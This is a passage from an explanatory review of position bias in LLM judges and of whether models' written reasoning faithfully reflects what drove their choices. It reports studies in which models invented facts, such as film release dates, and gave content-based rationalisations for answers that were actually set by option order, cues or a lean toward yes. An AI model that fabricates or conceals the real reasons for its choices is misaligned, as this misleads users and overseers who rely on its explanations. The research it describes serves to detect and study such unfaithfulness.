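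A better experiment gives the same model the same questions with different limits on how much it can think. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) did this with seven models and found that more thinking did not reliably reduce several human-like judgment biases. Models do not always use all the thinking they are allowed, so the experiment also measured how much they wrote. Adding an order swap at every limit would test whether extra reasoning changes position bias.

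### The truncation test

Researchers can also check when in the reasoning the model's answer becomes fixed. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced a test that stops a model partway through its reasoning and prompts it for an answer. If the model already gives its final answer when stopped at the start, the rest of the reasoning probably did not produce that answer.

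To apply the test to position bias, a researcher would need to run it on both orders:

1. Show the model a pair of options in both orders, and save the full reasoning and the choice each time.
2. Cut each piece of reasoning at several points, such as after every sentence or every tenth of the text.
3. Give the model the question again with only the reasoning up to the cut, and ask for its choice.
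4. At each cut, count the pairs on which the two orders lead to different winners.
5. Repeat some runs without swapping the order, to measure how often the choice changes by chance.

The table shows three patterns that this could produce, with invented flip rates.

| Reasoning kept | Reasoning removes the bias | Reasoning only justifies it | Reasoning creates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 8% |
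| A quarter | 24% | 30% | 13% |
| Half | 13% | 31% | 22% |
| All | 6% | 30% | 30% |

The final flip rate alone could not show whether the model was biased before it wrote anything (the second pattern) or became biased while reasoning (the third). The third pattern might occur because the model discusses the first option first and then judges the other against it.

In a variation on step 3, the researcher lets the model continue reasoning from each cut many times, instead of asking for an immediate answer, and records its final choices. If the model chooses each place about half the time when it continues after the first fifth of the text, but nearly always chooses the first place when it continues after the second, something in the second fifth probably committed it to that choice. These continuations show whether the model's choice could still change, whereas an immediate answer shows which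 option it favours at the cut.

Neither version is conclusive. Interrupting a model may itself make it fall back on position, which would exaggerate the early bias. If the answer stops changing halfway through, the model may have solved the problem and be checking its work in the remaining text, rather than rationalising. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore tracks accuracy as well as commitment to an answer.

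*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) followed models' decisions through their reasoning in a similar way, using pairs of cases that should have received the same decision. When the two final decisions differed, the gap between them had grown steadily as the model thought, until the model was confident of both. When they matched, the gap stayed near zero on average. The paper concludes that thinking mainly makes a model more certain of whatever decision it is already moving towards. This can resolve or strengthen a bias, depending on the evidence the model gathers.

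If position bias works the same way, reasoning might help with a maths question, where the evidence favours one answer, but harden an early lean between two similar essays. Buchanan and Foster's results suggest that reasoning also added to the bias in two models, as well as making them more certain. They estimated how strongly differences in return and risk drove each model's choices. If reasoning only made existing leanings more certain, this effect and the position bias should have grown by the same factor. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect of return and risk grew about fivefold and the position bias about fifteenfold. In Gemma 2 9B, the effect of return and risk hardly changed and the position bias tripled.

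### Yes to both questions

A model's reasoning can also support a bias by changing the facts. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?". They asked each question separately and told the models to reason before answering. Unless X and Y are equal, exactly one answer in each pair should be yes.

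In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking compared the release dates of two films. It answered yes 25 times out of 25 to one question and 23 times out of 25 to the reversed question. To support these answers, it gave release dates from 1987 to 2013 for one of the films, *Puratchikkaaran*. Further checks showed that the model could not give the real date.

The full test used 7,400 pairs of questions on 37 properties, such as the areas of US counties and the lengths of books. The researchers compared items with neighbouring values, so many of the comparisons were close. Each model answered every question ten times. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

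1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Its answers to all the questions of that type leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
3. The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

For example, a model might correctly say yes to one question nine times in ten, but correctly say no to the reverse only two times in ten. If 58% of its answers to questions of that type are yes, the pair meets the conditions. The conditions exclude many ordinary mistakes, which should not follow the model's overall tendency to answer yes or no so closely.

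| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended thinking | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of thinking | 7.4% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 3.2% |

These rates come from the June 2025 version of the paper, and a later revision reports much lower ones. All the models are now old.

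Claude's rate of unfaithful pairs fell greatly with a small thinking allowance but rose again with a larger one. Arcuschin and colleagues found that with the smaller allowance, Claude sometimes declined to answer because it lacked information, while with the larger one it kept reasoning and made up reasons for an answer. This explains only part of the increase. Claude gave 551 unfaithful pairs with the larger allowance, over 300 more than with the smaller one, and on only 104 of those 551 had it declined at least once with the smaller allowance.

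Part of the improvement from thinking may come from fewer slips in the final answer rather than fewer distorted facts. The researchers read a sample of the unfaithful pairs and found that Claude without extended thinking had often reasoned in the same way about both questions, then failed to reverse its final yes or no. It did this in 84% of its sampled pairs, compared with 29% when it had the smaller thinking allowance. In most of the other models, the most common problem was changing the facts between the two questions, which DeepSeek-R1 did in 79% of its sampled pairs. Models also switched standards, such as using a city's narrow boundaries to argue that it was smaller and its wider area to argue that it was larger.

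Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not lean toward an answer before it reasons. Rewording a question could lead the model to recall a different fact, which could then determine the answer. But the researchers could partly detect the models' leanings from internal activity before the reasoning began, which suggests that the models chose at least some of the facts to fit those leanings.

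A lean towards "yes" is a bias towards an answer rather than a position, but the two kinds of bias can look alike in this test. A model that tends to treat the first-named film as the later one will also answer yes to both "Is X later than Y?" and "Is Y later than X?". Asking whether each film is earlier than the other separates them, because a model that leans towards yes will still answer yes both times, while one that treats the first-named film as later will answer no both times. Arcuschin and colleagues asked questions in both directions, but their overall rates combine the results, so they do not show how much of the problem came from the order of the names.

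## Why explanations omit position, and how far the human parallel holds

A model can favour one position before it writes any reasoning, so the bias must come at least partly from how the model processes its prompt. Research on that processing partly explains why models favour certain positions, but it explains much less about why they leave position out of their reasons.

### Where the bias arises

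LLMs are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets a token draw on information from other tokens. Chatbots use a causal mask, which limits each token to what came before it. When a model compares two CVs, only its processing of the second can include a comparison with the other, so it processes them differently even if their text is identical.

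MIT's *Unpacking the bias of large language models* (2025) describes a mathematical analysis by Xinyi Wu and colleagues of the mask's effect over many layers. Every later token can draw on the first tokens, and each layer builds on the last, so the beginning of a text feeds into the result more often than the end does. According to the analysis, the mask alone biases the model towards the beginning, even if the training data contain no such bias, and extra layers strengthen the effect.

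Models also need positional encodings, signals that help them track where each word is. Some encodings tie words more strongly to their neighbours, which counteracts the pull towards the beginning, though less so in models with more layers. This may also help explain why some models favour the last option, which is usually nearest to where the answer begins. When the MIT researchers moved the answer around in a long text, models found it most reliably at the beginning and less reliably towards the middle, with a slight recovery near the end.

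Training data are a third source. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example that "A" may be more common than "D" in English text, which could make a model more likely to answer "A" whatever the question. Some of the models it tested avoided D, but D was also the last option, so the experiment could not show whether they were avoiding the letter or the position.

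None of this predicts which position a given model will favour. The mask is the same for every prompt, yet the models that Yin and colleagues tested switched from favouring the first option to favouring the last as the options got worse. A model's attention does not show where its bias lies either. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models chose from as many as 160 candidates, and most chose heavily from the front of the list, although how they spread their attention over it varied a lot. The preference remained when the candidates were numbered in reverse, so the numbers were not the main cause.

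### Removing information about position

A better way to test for a cause is to change a model's internal activity and see whether the bias changes. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this with five reward models, which score answers so that developers can train chatbots to produce high-scoring ones. In one of their tests, a question ended with a sentence listing four possible answers, and the correct one came either first or last. The options had no letters, so label bias could not affect the result. The intervention had four steps:

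1. Record the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, on examples with the correct answer first and on examples with it last.
2. Average each group and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to a length of 1, the difference is a direction *p* that tracks position.
3. For each new answer, measure how far its activity *h* extends along that direction, and subtract that part. What remains is *h* − (*p* · *h*)*p*.
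4. Score the answer from what remains.

The table shows the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between questions with the correct answer first and questions with it last.

| Reward model | School maths, before | After | General knowledge, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 37.2 | 8.7 | 19.1 | 18.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 24.3 | 19.1 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 18.2 | 16.2 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
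| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 4.4 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 5.5 |

Removing information about position narrowed every gap on the maths questions, so that information was clearly contributing to the bias. But more than half of the gap remained in three of the five models, and on general knowledge the removal had little effect or widened the gap, so position must also act through activity that a single direction does not capture. The removal otherwise did little harm, lowering average accuracy on a separate benchmark from 70.1% to 69.3%.

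Reward models produce a score without reasons, so these results don't directly show why explanations omit position. Fein and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a biased reward model could pass its bias on to chatbots trained with it.

### Predicting a flip from one order

Shaik and colleagues studied the internal activity of four small judges that do write reasons. Each judge saw a pair of answers in one order, then wrote brief reasoning, a confidence score and a verdict. The researchers recorded the activity just before the verdict and trained a linear probe on it, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the activity by a weight and adds up the results. The probe had to predict whether the verdict would flip if the answers were swapped, without seeing the swapped order.

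The probes were scored on how often they gave a higher risk score to a pair that flips than to a pair that does not. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The probes scored from 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.85 for Qwen3-8B. A comparison predictor without access to the internal activity used the judge's stated confidence, its verdict, the gap in probability between the two verdicts, and the lengths of the answers. It scored between 0.51 and 0.78. The probes also worked on a second set of questions without retraining.

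Shaik and colleagues warn against concluding that the judge knows its verdict depends on order but doesn't say so, because a probe can find information that the model itself never uses. The probe may be detecting something as simple as difficulty. On pairs that flipped, the judges' first verdicts were right 47% to 51% of the time, compared with 60% to 69% on the other pairs, so any activity in the model that tracks difficulty would help predict flips.

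A model may use information that it cannot report when it explains itself. A blood test can show that someone is short of iron, and the shortage can make that person tired, but that doesn't mean the person could have named the cause. Similarly, the probes show that information about flips is present, and the reward model study shows that some models use information about position, but no one has shown that a model can put either into words.

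### Three accounts of the omission

One account is that models imitate how people justify choices. Recruiters, reviewers and teachers write about the merits of what they chose, and hardly anyone writes "I preferred this one because I read it first". A model that learned to explain choices from such text would discuss content regardless of what caused its choice.

A second account is that the model infers its reasons from the options and the verdict, giving whatever would plausibly connect them, as Nisbett and Wilson believed the shoppers did. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) supports this by comparing models' descriptions of themselves with their behavior. The descriptions fitted other models about as well as the model that gave them. Similarly, the observers in the 1977 job applicant experiment did about as well as the participants.

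The models' self-descriptions were very consistent when the researchers asked again, so they were not noise. Models did hold some things back, but prompts that reduced this did not make their self-descriptions more accurate. The answers also contained some real information about behaviour, although in some models a higher self-rating went with less of the trait. *Strangers to Themselves* takes this as a sign that the information is present but gets garbled when models put it into words.

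To report a position bias, a model would need to predict what it would have chosen if the options had been in a different order. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested a similar ability by asking models to edit the details of a case, such as the floor area of a house, so that their own answer would change. The models were unreliable at this, even when prompted to imagine seeing the altered case afresh and predict their response.

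On the third account, the model has nothing to report because the bias never becomes a step in its reasoning. Position affects how the layers process the options, or which verdict the model finally gives, and the written reasoning contains only the results. This would help explain why models mention planted hints fairly often, since a hint is text they can quote.

The accounts are compatible. A bias that never reaches the text would leave a model to infer its reasons, and human writing would supply the theories it infers them from. But they make different predictions, and several experiments could show how much each contributes:

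1. Show a model its own two explanations, one from each order, with their conflicting verdicts, and ask what happened. If it now cites order, it had been missing the evidence. If it still finds a reason in the content, imitation is the better explanation.
2. Ask a second model to justify the first one's verdict without telling it how the first one reasoned. If the first model's mentions of order match its real flips no better than the second model's do, it has no private knowledge of the cause.
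3. Train a model to mention order on one task in the cases where order mattered, then test it on a new task. Mentions that rise on every pair would suggest that it has learned a phrase. Mentions that rise mainly on the pairs that flip would suggest some access to the cause.
4. Remove the information about position while a judge is writing its reasons, and separately when it gives its verdict. If the bias disappears only in the first case, position was working through the reasons.

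Hase and Potts have already done something like the third experiment for planted cues. The first experiment would take the least work, because researchers have already saved both explanations in many studies of LLM judges.

### Methods for finding unmentioned influences

Researchers usually have to guess which factor an explanation might be leaving out. *Biases in the Blind Spot* automates the guessing for decisions on jobs, loans and university places:

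1. A language model reads a few applications and suggests factors that might affect the decision, such as fluency in Spanish or formal writing.
2. It then writes two versions of many applications, one that strengthens the factor and one that weakens or removes it.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasoning.
4. A statistical test compares the cases in which only the first version succeeded with those in which only the second did.
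5. If the two numbers differ by more than chance would allow, and no more than 30% of the changed decisions come with reasoning that cites the factor, the method reports a hidden bias.

Claude Sonnet 4's treatment of religion in loan applications met both conditions. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the decisions that changed. The method also found biases that earlier studies had missed, including one in favour of Spanish-speaking applicants. But in 83% of the combinations of model and factor with no hidden bias to report, the factor did affect decisions and the model cited it.

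That last figure depends on a generous definition of citing a factor, which includes dismissing it as irrelevant. A judge that wrote "the order makes no difference here" and then followed the order would therefore not be counted as having a hidden bias. In an acknowledgement rate, the same sentence would count as a failure to acknowledge the order.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measure how much every factor matters and compare that with how often explanations cite it. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 had to say whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Most explanations cited skills, personality or age, and none cited gender. (The 54-year-old came first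 both times and won 26% and then 70% of the trials, an average of 48%, which leaves little room for a general preference for the first place.)

The method gives each factor two scores. The first is the factor's effect, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers after the factor changes and its answers before. It is 0 if the answers stay the same and grows as they differ more. In the nursing example, the effect is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.26) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.74) ≈ 0.42. The second score is the share of explanations that imply the factor mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two scores across all the factors in a question.

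Here is an invented example for a choice between two job applicants.

| Factor | Effect on the choice | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | 0.4 | 90% |
| Experience | 0.2 | 50% |
| Hobbies | 0 | 10% |
| Order of the applicants | 0.5 | 0% |

The correlation is 1 over the first three factors but falls to 0.17 when order is included. Researchers who didn't think to include order would conclude that the explanations were entirely faithful.

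This could easily happen, because both methods use a language model to list factors from the content of the case. The decisions in *Biases in the Blind Spot* also concern one applicant at a time, so there is no order of applicants to vary. Either method could cover position if researchers added an order swap by hand. Even then, the statistical test in *Biases in the Blind Spot* would miss a judge whose decisions flip equally often in both directions, because it detects only an imbalance between the two.

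### Comparing models with the shoppers

The closest match to the experiment with four identical pairs of stockings is one by Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*. They asked models to choose one of four arbitrary codes, ZK, MP, RV and QT, and told them that the codes had no meaning and any choice was acceptable. Grok 3 chose whichever code came first in all 50 trials, a far stronger bias than the shoppers' preference for the right. A Cohere model chose RV in 47 of 48 usable trials, wherever it appeared. This is a label bias, which the stocking experiment could not have revealed. Across 711 combinations of model, task and set of labels, models significantly favoured the first position in 266 and avoided it in 211.

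Some of these prompts also asked for an explanation, and Satla and Nagaraj found examples in which a model read meaning into a code that the prompt had said was meaningless. That looks very much like shoppers praising the knit of one of four identical pairs of stockings. The researchers inspected only four such examples, though, and did not validate the keyword search they used on the rest. The shoppers' explanations are also easier to excuse, because asking which pair is the best quality implies that one of them is, whereas these prompts left room for a model to say that it had picked a code at random.

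The evidence that people leave out position when nobody asks about it is better than the evidence that models do. None of the shoppers cited position, but the studies that measured strong order effects in models mostly did not count what the models' explanations cited. The parallel between people and models rests on individual examples and on studies of factors other than position.

The shoppers also denied the effect when the interviewers suggested it. No published study seems to have asked a model whether order affected its choice after order had changed that choice. The closest study, *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), added cues to moral dilemmas to push models towards one choice, then asked them whether the prompt had contained an attempt to influence them and whether it had worked. Sometimes a cue backfired and made the opposite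 choice significantly more common. In 78% of these cases, the model correctly identified the cue and said that it had had no effect. The model said that there had been no attempt to influence it in only 0.1% of them.

These models were like the students who remembered the word pairs but did not think the pairs had affected their answers. Order is a harder case, since a list has to be in some order and the order isn't meant to persuade anyone. A direct question about order would also need a control, because models tend to agree with suggestions and a model might say that order had affected its choice just because it was asked. Researchers would have to ask the question both after choices that stayed the same when the options were swapped and after choices that changed, then check whether the model says yes more often when the choice changed.

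Unlike the shoppers, models can give their reasons before they choose. Reasons given afterwards may simply be inferred from the choice, and *DERELAB* (2026) measured this weakness. Six models first answered whether a conclusion still followed given new information, then whether the information had strengthened or weakened it. When the questions were reversed, most of the models became worse at telling whether the information strengthened or weakened the conclusion. A model that has already answered that the conclusion no longer follows can infer that the information weakened it, so part of the apparent understanding came from the earlier answer.

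Models also tend to defend an answer they can see. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model was more reluctant to change its first answer when that answer remained visible, including when it only had to say which of two numbers was even. An explanation that follows a verdict is therefore likely to support the verdict, whatever produced it. In choice blindness, people similarly defend choices they never made. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that they explain these choices in much the same language as their real ones. Asking a model for its reasons before its verdict removes this problem, but position can then shape the reasons.

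The experiment is easier to repeat with models than with people, because a model starts afresh every time, whereas nobody can wipe a shopper's memory before reversing the row. Satla and Nagaraj used this to compare reordering with exact repetition on 50 questions with known answers. In ten models, reordering the options changed 113 of 500 answers and repeating the prompt changed 26, so most of the changes came from order. Answers from 13 other models barely changed, with reordering changing two of 645 and repetition changing one.

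The bias itself may not be stable, however. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5, judging the same film summaries twice on one day, chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other. Someone who ran the test only once could have found either a strong recency bias or none.

### Whether models believe their reasons

When healthy people confabulate, they sincerely believe their explanations. It is unclear whether a language model believes anything, so "confabulation" applies to models only in a looser sense, meaning a fluent explanation of a choice, given without knowledge of what caused it.

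Consistency is one measurable sign of belief, and the self-descriptions in *Strangers to Themselves* were very consistent. But a model could give the same account every time because it learned one general description of AI assistants. Another sign is behavior that matches the stated reasons. A person who believes that sheerness matters will look for sheer stockings next time, and a model judge whose explanations cite detail should prefer the more detailed of two new answers. Neither sign would settle whether the model believes its reasons in the way a person does. That question matters less to readers of an explanation, who are misled in the same way whether or not the model believed it.

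The shoppers may have denied the effect of position out of embarrassment, which also has only a rough counterpart in models. Developers train models to seem fair and competent, and this could discourage similar admissions even if the models feel nothing.

### People with a stronger bias

Models are not always more prone to position bias than people. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapted the Music Lab experiment, in which people chose songs by unknown bands. Each of 13 models, playing many different listeners, saw 48 song titles in random order and picked four. Most models chose about equally often from every part of the list. Only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini showed a modest preference for early titles, much weaker than that of the people in the original experiment.

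The likely reason is effort, since few people will study 48 titles with equal care, whereas a model processes the whole list before it answers. The comparison is also rough because the people heard the songs, decided for themselves how many to try, and chose from different titles, so Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures only as a general guide. The shoppers had only four pairs to inspect and looked at them all, so fatigue is a poor explanation of their bias.

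Models can also show position bias when choosing from long lists, as they did with the 160 candidates in *Overwhelmed by Choice*. One difference is that the song experiment gave each simulated listener favourite genres, which may have provided a basis for choosing unrelated to order.

### Incomplete reasons and false ones

Newell and Shanks's defence of the shoppers can be adapted to models. A judge may give more weight to the details of whichever answer it processes first. If so, a judge that cites those details is giving a real reason but leaving out that order gave it extra weight. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) draws the same distinction for people. Someone who says "I chose this response because it was helpful" may be accurately describing how the response came across, without identifying the features that made it seem helpful.

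Ebadian and colleagues' study of experiment plans fits this defence, because models that chose correctly in only one order had usually found the real flaw. The causal mask also makes the defence more plausible, because a model processes the second option with the first already in context.

But the defence does not cover every explanation. GPT-4 called whichever etiquette answer came first more detailed, and two answers can't each be more detailed than the other. A person could reasonably reply that each seemed more detailed at the time, but there is no independent evidence of how anything seemed to a model.

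An incomplete reason can mislead as badly as a false one. Someone who reads that a model chose an answer because it covers the dress code will expect the model to choose that answer when it is listed second too.

To test whether a particular reason is incomplete or false, researchers can remove the content that the judge cited and then swap the order. The table shows two patterns they might find, with invented figures for how often the answer wins.

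| Version of the answer | The cited detail has no effect | Order changes the weight of the detail |
|---|---|---|
| With dress code, shown first | 90% | 90% |
| With dress code, shown second | 10% | 60% |
| Without dress code, shown first | 90% | 50% |
| Without dress code, shown second | 10% | 50% |

*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) applies a related test to rejections by comparing direct repairs of a candidate with changes that add irrelevant content. Nobody seems to have combined such a test with an order swap. The judge's explanation would be incomplete in the right-hand pattern, because the detail did help and the order determined how much it helped. The explanation would be false in the other pattern, even though the answer does cover dress code.
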